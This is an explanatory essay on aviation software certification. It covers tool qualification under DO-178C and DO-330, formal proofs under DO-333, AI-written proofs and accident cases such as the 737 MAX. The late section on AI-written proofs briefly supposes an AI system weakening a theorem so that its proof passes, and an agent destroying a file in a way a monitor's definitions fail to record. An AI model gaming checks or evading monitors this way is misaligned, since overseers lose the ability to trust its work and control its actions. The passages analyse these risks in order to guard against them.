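Avionics projects rely on software tools for much of their work. A compiler turns source code into the program that runs on the aircraft, one tool measures test coverage, and another checks the code against the project's coding rules. Any of these tools may have faults. If a coverage tool wrongly reports 100% for the spoiler software, nobody will look for the missing test.

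### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification means showing that a team can rely on a tool for a particular purpose. DO-178C specifies when a team must qualify a tool, and a companion document, DO-330, specifies how. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a team must qualify a tool if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires.

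Whether a team must qualify a tool therefore depends on how the team uses it. Projects usually do not qualify compilers, despite their complexity, because the tests of the finished software also check what the compiler produced. A team must qualify a code generator, which turns diagrams into source code, unless programmers review its code against the diagrams.

DO-178B had two classes of tool. "Verification tools" could only miss errors. "Development tools" could insert them, and had to meet the same objectives as the flight software. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, points out that this was not always sensible. If a flight computer runs out of memory, the aircraft may be in danger, but if a code generator does so, an engineer has to run it again. DO-178C replaced the two classes with three criteria:

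- Criterion 1 applies to a tool that could insert an error into the software, such as a code generator.
- Criterion 2 applies to a tool that could miss an error, if the team also uses its results to justify dropping some other check or development step.
- Criterion 3 applies to a tool that could miss an error, if the team relies on it only for the check that it performs.

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 in one project and criterion 3 in another. Suppose an analysis tool reports that no calculation in the spoiler software can overflow, or produce a number too large for the computer to store. If the team uses this result only as a check of the code, criterion 3 applies. If the team also stops testing how the software responds to overflow, criterion 2 applies. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several filters, each of which may catch errors the others miss, and that using a tool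 under criterion 2 removes one of them.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level, or TQL.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, with another check or step dropped (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with nothing else dropped (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

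TQL-1 has 76 objectives, and meeting them takes about as much work as developing the flight software. TQL-5, which covers most tools, has 14. At TQL-5, the team writes down what the tool has to do for the project and tests whether it does, without needing any information about how the tool was built. TQL-4 also requires a description of all the tool's functions, some detail about its design, and evidence that the tool complies with the description.

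Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, notes that DO-330 includes validation, which DO-178C leaves to the systems engineers. The team using the tool must check that its stated requirements for the tool are complete and relevant to the objectives it wants the tool to satisfy. It must also consider whether any known faults affect the way it uses the tool.

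Writing those requirements can be harder than it looks. In *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, done for the FAA, Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) ran a trial test suite on three coverage tools and found anomalies in all three. Engineers had long disagreed about the exact definitions of decision coverage and MC/DC, and a team that misunderstands MC/DC cannot tell whether a tool measures it correctly.

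### What happens when a tool changes

A team qualifies one version of a tool for use on one specific system in one operating environment. The next project can reuse the evidence if it uses the same version in the same way, in the same environment and at the same or a lower TQL. If only the environment changes, for example because the company buys new workstations, the team must show that the earlier test conditions still represent the conditions of use. If the tool changes, the team must analyse the effects and repeat the affected checks.

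*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) emphasises that the burden of proof is on the applicant. When a qualified tool changes, its old qualification lapses unless the applicant shows that it still holds. The size of the change matters less than whether it affects the link between the tool's output and the objective that output is supposed to satisfy. A redesigned menu in a coverage tool would not affect this link, but a one-line change to how the tool counts conditions might.

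A team can also use a tool's good record to justify relying on it more. Pothon describes a team that first qualifies a tool at TQL-5 while continuing all its other checks. If the records later show that one of those checks never found an error, the team can propose dropping that check and use the tool's history as part of the evidence for qualifying the tool at TQL-4.

### An AI model as author or reviewer

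Under these rules, an AI model may write Level A code without being qualified as a tool if people or qualified tools do every check the standard requires. The team verifies the particular code it keeps, so it does not matter that the model might write different code if asked again.

If the team wanted to skip those checks, criterion 1 would apply, and at Level A the model would have to meet all 76 objectives. The maker of a conventional code generator can list the rules the generator uses to translate diagrams into code, then test each rule. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone designed. Qualifying today's models to write unchecked Level A code is therefore not realistic.

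The requirements for an AI reviewer appear much less strict. If its approval replaces a human code review and nothing else, criterion 3 applies, so it needs only TQL-5, even at Level A. A program that checks code layout also needs TQL-5. The team would not have to know anything about the model's training.

The difficulty is in showing that the reviewer does its job. A layout checker might have to report every line longer than 100 characters, which is easy to test. An AI reviewer would have to report every place where the code departs from its requirements. The team could plant faults and count how many it catches. If the reviewer misses a fraction *p* of faults, the chance that it catches all of *n* planted ones is

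(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is about 5%. A reviewer that catches 300 faults out of 300 could therefore plausibly have a miss rate of 1%.

The problem is worse when a tool's answers vary. A layout checker that catches a long line once will catch it every time, but a model may catch a fault during qualification and miss the same fault in use. The team would have to run each test many times and report a detection rate. Turning off the randomness in the model's answers would make them more repeatable, but the model might still give a different verdict if someone renamed a variable.

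The reviewer would fall under another criterion if it were given more to do. If it is allowed to correct the faults it finds, it can also introduce new ones, so criterion 1 applies unless someone verifies the corrections. If the team runs fewer tests because the reviewer approved the code, criterion 2 applies. At Levels A and B, the team would then need a complete description of the model's functions, which nobody has for a general-purpose model.

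Every new version of a model is a changed tool. For a conventional tool, the developer can list the routines that changed and repeat the tests that involve them. Retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere, so the team would probably have to repeat the whole qualification. The team could instead keep using one version, but it would miss later improvements and need the provider to keep that version available and unaltered.

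Pothon also says that when a team uses a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one, a single error must not affect both tools. Separate development teams, separate processes or different techniques can help prevent this, and any components the tools share, such as libraries, need attention. An AI model that checks another model's work would often fail to meet this condition, because the two models' errors tend to be correlated.

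### What DO-333 requires of a proof

Proofs can replace some tests under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. A model is formal if its notation has an exact mathematical meaning, so that an analysis can cover every possible input instead of only some.

An applicant who wants a proof to count towards certification must use a sound method and a faithful model of the software. A sound method never reports that a property holds when it might be false, though it may raise false alarms or fail to reach an answer. A faithful model matches how the software behaves on the real machine, so a proof about a model whose numbers can grow without limit would not apply to a flight computer whose numbers overflow.

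CHECK_SPEED, the routine that implements DLR-1, could have the following formal requirement, which programmers call a contract:

- **Assumption:** each wheel-speed reading is a whole number from 0 to 400 knots.
- **Guarantee:** WHEELS_FAST is true exactly when the last five readings all exceed 60 knots.

There are 401⁵, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of five readings, and testing them all at 100 per second would take more than 3,000 years. A proof covers all of them at once. If the programmer typed "at least 60" instead of "more than 60", no valid proof would exist, even if nobody thought to test 60.

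However, a faulty sensor might report minus 5 knots, and the proof does not cover that case. Moy and Ledinot write in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013) that engineers have to know, understand and justify every assumption. The team would need to show that another part of the system blocks impossible readings, or extend the contract to include them.

Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, since no test runs the code. DO-333 replaces it with four activities:

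- The team confirms that every requirement has a proof and that every assumption has a justification.
- It checks that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- It shows that no output depends on an input that should not affect it.
- It looks for extraneous code by review or some other non-formal analysis.

The last activity remains informal because no practical tool can find every piece of unreachable code without overwhelming its users with false alarms. Moy and Ledinot also acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements. Proving every spoiler contract would not reveal the missing requirement about taking off again.

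### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus began moving proof methods from research into its software teams in 2001. For parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport, it replaced some tests of individual functions with what it called "unit proof". Designers wrote the low-level requirements as contracts, and programmers wrote the code in C. A proof tool then tried to show that each function met its contract, and engineers examined the results.

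The proofs did not replace all testing. The high-level requirements were still in ordinary language, and engineers used tests to check that the parts worked together, responded in time and ran correctly on the hardware. The proofs applied to the source code, so Airbus also had to analyse the compiler's output to make sure the proved properties still held after compilation.

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort than unit testing, even including the extra work. It helped most in maintenance, because the tool could repeat the proofs automatically after a change. Their co-authors included an Airbus engineer and employees of verification tool companies, so they had reasons to present the method favourably. But Airbus kept using it on successive aircraft programmes. Under DO-178B, Airbus had to get the authorities to agree to the method as an alternative to the standard, whereas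 DO-333 now provides for it directly.

Dassault used proofs to check whether abnormal inputs could break the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. Engineers had previously relied on manual arguments because testing was costly and inconclusive. In the experimental proof process, one automated method proved about 85% of a few hundred properties, and other provers handled the rest.

### Proofs written by AI

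Until recently, proofs took so much work that engineers used them only for small and very critical programs. The best-known example is seL4, the kernel, or core, of an operating system. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) cites 20 person-years of work to verify its roughly 8,700 lines of code, or about half a working day per line.

Kleppmann predicted that AI would make such work cheap, because nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof. A proof checker, a program that applies fixed logical rules, rejects any invalid step, and the AI has to try again. By DO-330's logic, the AI model needs no qualification because the checker verifies its output. The team would have to qualify only the checker, which is small enough for people to study closely.

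Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for faults by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude started from existing test programs and proved that they would not crash on any input within set limits. It also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and had to fix some of them before a proof was possible.

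These proofs are much weaker than the one for seL4, so the two costs are not directly comparable. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show that certain programs end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The spoiler code with misplaced brackets would meet that standard, because it raises the spoilers at the wrong time but never crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply to 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. However, the proofs are about compiled code, so they avoid the gap between source and compiled code that Airbus had to close separately.

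The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an even clearer case of accepting AI work on evidence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean community certified it the next day. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted on November 22 that nobody yet understood the proof.

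The certification followed four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier for judging AI-written Lean proofs. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof met all of them:

| Question | How the community answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the statement correct? | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
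| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and produced the same proof file. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's own checker and several independent ones, in different programming languages, accepted it. |

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded further checks on the day of release. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof did not assume what it was meant to show. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which matters because an altered definition in the library could make a false theorem look true.

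Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a Claude model helped check work that Claude had helped write. The verdict depended on conventional programs that anyone could rerun, and many people did. Claude's involvement in both the work and the checks would have been a serious weakness if the verdict had depended on Claude's opinion of the proof.

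### What people still have to read

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that Claude had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. People can accept the result without reading all that code, but someone has to check that the theorem is stated correctly. If it were stated for n greater than 3, the proof could be valid and still not cover n = 3.

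Reviewers also need to read the definitions behind the statement. A formula can look right and mean something else. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because that type has no negative values. A badly written definition can also make a theorem empty. Suppose someone defines a "valid reading" in the spoiler example as one that is both above 60 knots and below 50 knots. No such reading exists, so a checker would accept a proof that the software responds correctly to every valid reading, whatever the code did. For the Riemann hypothesis, readers had to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, the function the hypothesis is about, but experts had examined that definition before the proof existed.

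For software, someone also has to check that the formal model matches the real system, including whether the processor behaves as the model describes, whether real inputs stay within the stated limits, and whether the program runs as the proof assumes. Pure mathematics does not have this problem, which is one reason the community could certify the Riemann proof within a day.

It also matters who writes the statement, and when. Alpöge could not adjust Mathlib's statement to suit the proof. An AI system that writes both the theorem and the proof could weaken the theorem until it became provable, and the checker would accept the result. A team could prevent this by having someone else write the statement and putting it in a baseline before the system starts looking for a proof.

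Suppose an AI system proves that a monitoring program records every file that an agent deletes. A reviewer could skip the proof and read perhaps a page of definitions to see what counts as a deletion. If overwriting a file with blanks does not count, an agent could destroy the file without leaving a record, and the theorem would still be true. Many claims in safety research cannot be stated formally, so they cannot be reviewed this way.

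## What the safety record shows

Rushby wrote in 2011 that investigators had never ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error. In *Making the Implicit Explicit* (2013), Holloway called the evidence for DO-178B's success "quite strong". Software has also saved many lives. Half of all aviation deaths used to occur when disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground or a mountain, and a warning system that depends on software has largely eliminated these accidents.

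Rushby's statement was narrower than it sounds. It excluded software on the ground, although a misconfigured ground database contributed to the 1997 crash of a Korean Air flight in Guam. It also excluded crashes in which the software did what its designers intended but the intention was wrong.

That second exclusion has mattered much more since two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) identified flight control software as a contributor to both accidents. The old claim is true only if "software error" means code that departs from its requirements.

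### Earlier accidents and incidents

The invented ground-spoiler example resembles a real accident. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. Its spoilers would deploy only if both main landing-gear legs carried enough weight or the wheels were turning fast enough. The pilots expected a crosswind and touched down on one leg first, and the wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up. The code met its requirement, but the requirement defined being on the ground poorly, and about nine seconds passed before the spoilers rose. The aircraft ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire, and two people died. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but added that the design had limited the crew's use of the brakes.

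In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines and diverted to Amsterdam, critically low on fuel. Rushby (2007), in *Scientific Certification*, explains that two computers managed the fuel, and the one that rated itself healthier controlled the data connection to other systems. Both had faults. The one in control could not transmit but kept control anyway, and the backup systems stayed idle because the computers had not both reported failure. Each step followed the design, which did not provide for a computer that rated itself healthy but could not transmit.

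Six months later a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth and slowed almost to a stall. The unit that measured the aircraft's motion contained several accelerometers, one of which had failed in 2001. The software had excluded that accelerometer's readings, but it began using them again when another accelerometer failed. The crew returned safely. This case is the hardest to classify, because the Australian Transport Safety Bureau described an anomaly in the software itself that testing and certification had missed. But Rushby, who reviewed several such incidents, traces them all to flawed requirements.

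The same bureau investigated Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 that twice pitched down without warning on 7 October 2008. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. One of the aircraft's three data units had sent brief false spikes in its readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The flight control computers' rule was to use the last good value for 1.2 seconds after detecting a spike. If a second spike arrived just as that period ended, they could accept it as real. The code followed the rule, but the rule's designers had not foreseen two spikes with that spacing. Investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

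### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor, and their housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack passed a threshold. It then moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

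MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the two sensors differed by 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

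A requirements-based test of this behaviour would supply a high angle of attack and check for a nose-down command, and the software would pass. The test could not reveal that the angle was false, because under the requirement a single sensor's reading counted as the true angle.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, and classified this failure condition as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe applies only to conditions that someone has recognised as catastrophic, so the "major" classification allowed a design that could fail because of one bad sensor. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft for its return to service, the first two safety issues it listed were the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands.

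The classification depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, trim away the extra force at once, and follow a memorised procedure if the trouble continued. Boeing used the same assumptions on all its models, and FAA guidance supported them.

Boeing also tested the condition with pilots in a simulator, but its engineers simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor triggered MCAS and also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single problem the simulator pilots faced. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight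 had the same fault and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, but the NTSB found that even they had not responded as Boeing assumed.

The requirements also grew during development. Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds and later extended it to low ones. It repeated the pilot evaluation after a change in March 2016 and kept the "major" classification. But the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment never described the extension, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review panel came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes an earlier inspector general's report that FAA flight test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers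 did not, the kind of gap that change impact analysis is meant to close.

Delegation made the gap harder to notice. The FAA initially let Boeing's delegated staff accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and later handed over more. It kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS at first, then delegated those too. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, for five aircraft programmes, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people.

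The panel objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. It did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. It also found signs of undue pressure on the delegated engineers, who had to try to settle difficulties inside Boeing before involving the FAA's specialists. The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That judgement is counterfactual, but someone reading the safety assessment afresh would have had an obvious question to ask about the single sensor.

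The Department of Transportation OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blaming faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Both verdicts can be true, but the first is more worrying for anyone who wants to copy the process, because it suggests that enforcing the existing rules would not be enough.

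Like the software in the Warsaw and Qantas 72 accidents, MCAS met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. The mistakes were in the hazard classification and the system requirements, which DO-178C takes as given. This partly defends the software standard but does very little to defend the certification regime as a whole, which is what passengers depend on.

### Wrong requirements as the main cause

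Rushby concludes more broadly that essentially all flight software failures come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. He suspects that the problems arise when engineers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements. A reviewer can confirm that a software requirement matches the system requirement it came from without considering situations that neither covers.

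Rushby acknowledges a weakness in the evidence. Companies do not publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about a flaw only when it causes an incident serious enough for an official report.

Robyn Lutz had better access for her 1993 study of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She examined 387 software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing, when they put the parts together and tested the whole. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft arose mostly from differences between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed to work, or from misunderstandings of how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Few were coding mistakes inside one module.

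Both sets of evidence come from late in the software's life. Programmers make plenty of coding errors, but reviews and early tests remove most of them because reviewers and testers can compare the code with a requirement. Nobody has an equally definite document to compare the first requirement with. The pattern therefore shows that mistakes in requirements are more likely to survive, as one would expect if the checks on code work well, but it doesn't show that engineers make the most mistakes there.

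Requirements are even harder to get right when systems interact. Rushby cites a take-off during which the slats on the front of the wings, which provide extra lift at low speed, retracted because of false signals about the thrust reversers. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. Each system's requirements can look sensible to the people who wrote them, and the danger appears only when one system acts on bad data from another.

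### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

If engineers could measure the failure rate of finished software directly, they would not have to argue about how well the process works. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long that would take. They considered a system that may have at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, its mean time to failure must be at least

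10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

Testers who run several copies at once can divide the waiting time by the number of copies.

| Copies under test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate, so a useful test would take even longer. Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is ten times less strict than the target in this example, but even a tenth of the test times in the table would be impractical.

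Testers could also try to show that the software runs for a long time without failing at all. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, they need this chance to be at most 5% when λ equals 10⁻⁹, which requires

T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate 3 billion flight hours, so even a perfect service record cannot confirm the target while the aircraft type is still flying.

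Correcting faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement would still take too long, although some researchers hoped it would save time. Butler and Finelli tried this method with published data on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections. But because each remaining fault is rarer than the last, the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

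Reliability testing can take much less time for systems that rarely have to act. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. If a system received one input a month and testers could run each test in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's method would need only 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that where they can, only following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This does not justify the billion-hour figure for flight controls. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that science can support only relatively modest claims.

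### How good the software would have to be

Rushby uses the safety record to estimate how likely Level A software is to be "perfect" in the sense introduced earlier, meaning that it would never suffer a safety failure however long it ran. The chance that a program fails when called on has two parts:

P(fails) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

The first part is zero, because perfect software never fails. If assessors put upper limits on the two numbers in the second part, they get an upper limit on failure:

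P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails if imperfect)

Different industries focus on different factors in this product. Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a protection system is imperfect, so they set the first number to 1 and ask for enough random testing to bring the second below about 10⁻³. If they accepted that good development practice lowers the first number to 10⁻¹, they could get the same result with much less testing, enough to bring the second below about 10⁻². Aviation regulators give no credit for the second number, in effect setting it to 1, and rely entirely on the first. Taken literally, a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ would then mean that fewer than one Level A program in a billion is imperfect.

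Rushby doubts this. The software involved in the known incidents had flown for far fewer than 10⁹ hours, so the failure rate of recent software may be about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also put aircraft through an enormous amount of system testing, for which DO-178B gives no credit. This could plausibly limit the chance that an imperfect program fails to 10⁻³. Dividing one by the other gives

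P(imperfect) ≈ 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

On these figures, Level A development may leave a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the software is imperfect, which is impressive but 100,000 times higher than the literal reading implies. Rushby presents this as a sketch that leaves out several complications, such as the difference between failures per hour and failures per demand.

Even 10⁻⁴ may be too optimistic, because the record constrains only the product of the two numbers. A 10⁻¹ chance of imperfection and a 10⁻⁶ chance of failure would give the same 10⁻⁷. The flaw behind Qantas 72 caused one known event in 28 million hours, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, far below 10⁻³. If most remaining flaws are that hard to trigger, imperfect programs could be common and the record would look just as good. The record is therefore much better evidence that certified software seldom fails dangerously than that it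 seldom contains a dangerous flaw. This difference matters when conditions change, because a flaw that was almost impossible to trigger on one aircraft may be easy to trigger on another.

### Rival explanations of a good record

Incident reports almost never involve code that fails to match its requirements. DO-178C may be the reason, since its objectives concentrate on making code match its requirements. This correspondence is the best evidence in the standard's favour.

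But Rushby describes some of the flaws behind the known incidents as "egregious" and wonders how they passed. Perhaps the standard is weaker than it looks and the companies make up the difference. Few companies develop aircraft systems, and most have done so for a long time and have a safety culture in which engineers try to meet a standard's purpose as well as its wording. Boeing and Airbus have also worked closely with their suppliers, which helps to catch problems in how systems interact. If this explains the record, it should get worse as manufacturers move work to companies without that tradition and supervise them less, even if every objective in the standard stays the same. Rushby was already worried about this trend in 2011. The 737 MAX complicates this explanation, because Boeing had as much experience as any company in the industry, and that experience evidently did not protect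 its safety culture from pressure.

Slow change may have helped too. Airliners resemble one another, and major innovations arrive in generations 10 or 20 years apart, so a rule that worked for the last aircraft will probably work for the next, and a committee that takes years to revise a standard can keep up. MCAS fits this explanation, because oversight was weak when a new function looked like an old one. Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing trim function, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought it should have counted as new and received more attention from the FAA.

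The aviation industry also learns from its failures with unusual care. Investigators examine every accident and serious incident and publish what they find, and the lessons go into later standards and designs. This learning depends on failures that people can see and trace to a cause. After the 737 MAX crashes, the inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. Two are still listed as open, including one on the rule that lets a modified aircraft meet some older regulations. For the 737 MAX, some of those regulations dated from 1967.

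The last candidate is the system testing in Rushby's calculation. Manufacturers run the software on test rigs with real hardware, then fly the aircraft for many hours before it carries passengers. This testing can find wrong requirements as well as wrong code, because testers can see the aircraft behave badly even when the software meets its requirements. It cannot establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, but manufacturers can use it to find and remove flaws that would otherwise appear every few thousand hours.

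These explanations are probably all true to some extent, but nobody knows how much each one contributes. This matters a great deal to any other field that wants to borrow from aviation. The field can copy the objectives if they account for most of aviation's safety, but if most of it comes from culture, investigation and stable designs, copying the objectives would produce similar documents and much less safety.

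### Missing studies and missing reasons

A direct test of the standard would settle some of this, but researchers have not done one. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway find little compelling evidence that any of the main safety-critical software standards works overall. As the title suggests, relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment on the public, and it will not show whether the standard works unless someone collects the right data.

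They find the argument from aviation's history unconvincing. Developers who comply with the standard may build safe aircraft because they are careful rather than because they comply. No one has properly measured the correlation between compliance and safety, either. The standard has changed over time, assessors have interpreted it differently, and accidents are too rare to compare. At a workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised in 2014, several participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared.

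Researchers would first have to agree on what it means for a standard to work. A standard might limit the uncertainty about whether software is safe, or prevent particular mistakes that caused trouble before. It might teach developers good habits and keep incompetent companies out of the market. Or its main value might be to give certifiers the power to refuse approval, in which case the exact objectives would matter less than the skill of the people enforcing them. Evidence that a standard does one of these things would be little evidence that it does the others.

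Each method of study also has an obstacle. Companies could compare in-service defects across software levels, but they treat those records as confidential. Experiments like those on MC/DC described earlier can isolate one technique, but a technique may work only in combination with others. Professional engineers rarely have time to take part in experiments, and students may not resemble them. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect and anonymise company data, and that employers could lend engineers to researchers, just as they already let engineers review papers.

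Without such studies, one could at least ask why DO-178C's drafters chose each objective. In work for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon tried to find out by reconstructing the standard's argument. They refused to guess at reasons that neither the standard nor its supporting documents gave, so many links in the reconstructed argument amount to little more than a statement that the evidence is enough because the standard requires it.

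When the committee that wrote DO-178C tried to set out a full rationale for it, members broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were necessary, but agreed little about why. They agreed even less about why a given objective should apply at one software level and not another. Holloway and Graydon conclude that such reasons are difficult, and perhaps often impossible, to recover afterwards. They suspect that this is partly why different assessors demand different things from applicants.

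Holloway's earlier paper includes a preliminary sorting of the 71 Level A objectives, which shows how indirect much of the evidence is. Of these, 21 seemed likely to belong to the main argument that the software is correct. Another 36 would support confidence in that argument, for example by showing that the tests exercised the code or that the team controlled its versions. The other 14 provide context, such as an agreed plan. Removing one of the 36 would make existing errors harder to notice without adding new ones, and nobody has measured the size of this effect.

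DO-178C relies on other engineers for the safety assessment and the system requirements, which also limits where it is useful. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would poorly serve industries in which software developers write their own requirements. Those developers could meet every objective and prove only that they had built what they decided to build. Most research teams, human or AI, work this way, since they choose their own question and decide what would count as an answer.

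## How aviation handles software the standard does not fit

DO-178C works only if someone can state what the software must do in enough detail for a programmer to code it. Trained neural networks do not meet this condition, but aircraft makers want to use them for tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as seeing in fog. Regulators are writing new objectives for machine learning. Another proposal is to let applicants make their own case for the software instead of meeting a fixed list of objectives.

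### Why a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose a company is building a system that finds the runway in a camera image and outlines it on the pilot's display. The requirement is "recognise a runway", and no designer can turn that into low-level requirements. A rule such as "look for a long grey strip with white markings" fails when snow covers the markings, and also describes some motorways. The company instead collects thousands of images in which people have outlined the runway. A training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network's outlines match the human ones.

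*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how neural networks disrupt the standard's chain of evidence. The number 60 in the spoiler software traces to a system requirement, but a weight of 0.0173 in the runway network does not trace to anything, because no person chose it and it has no meaning on its own. Structural coverage also becomes uninformative, because a network puts every image through the same multiplications and additions. Every neuron takes part to some degree, so a single photograph can achieve 100% coverage even if the network draws the runway in the wrong place.

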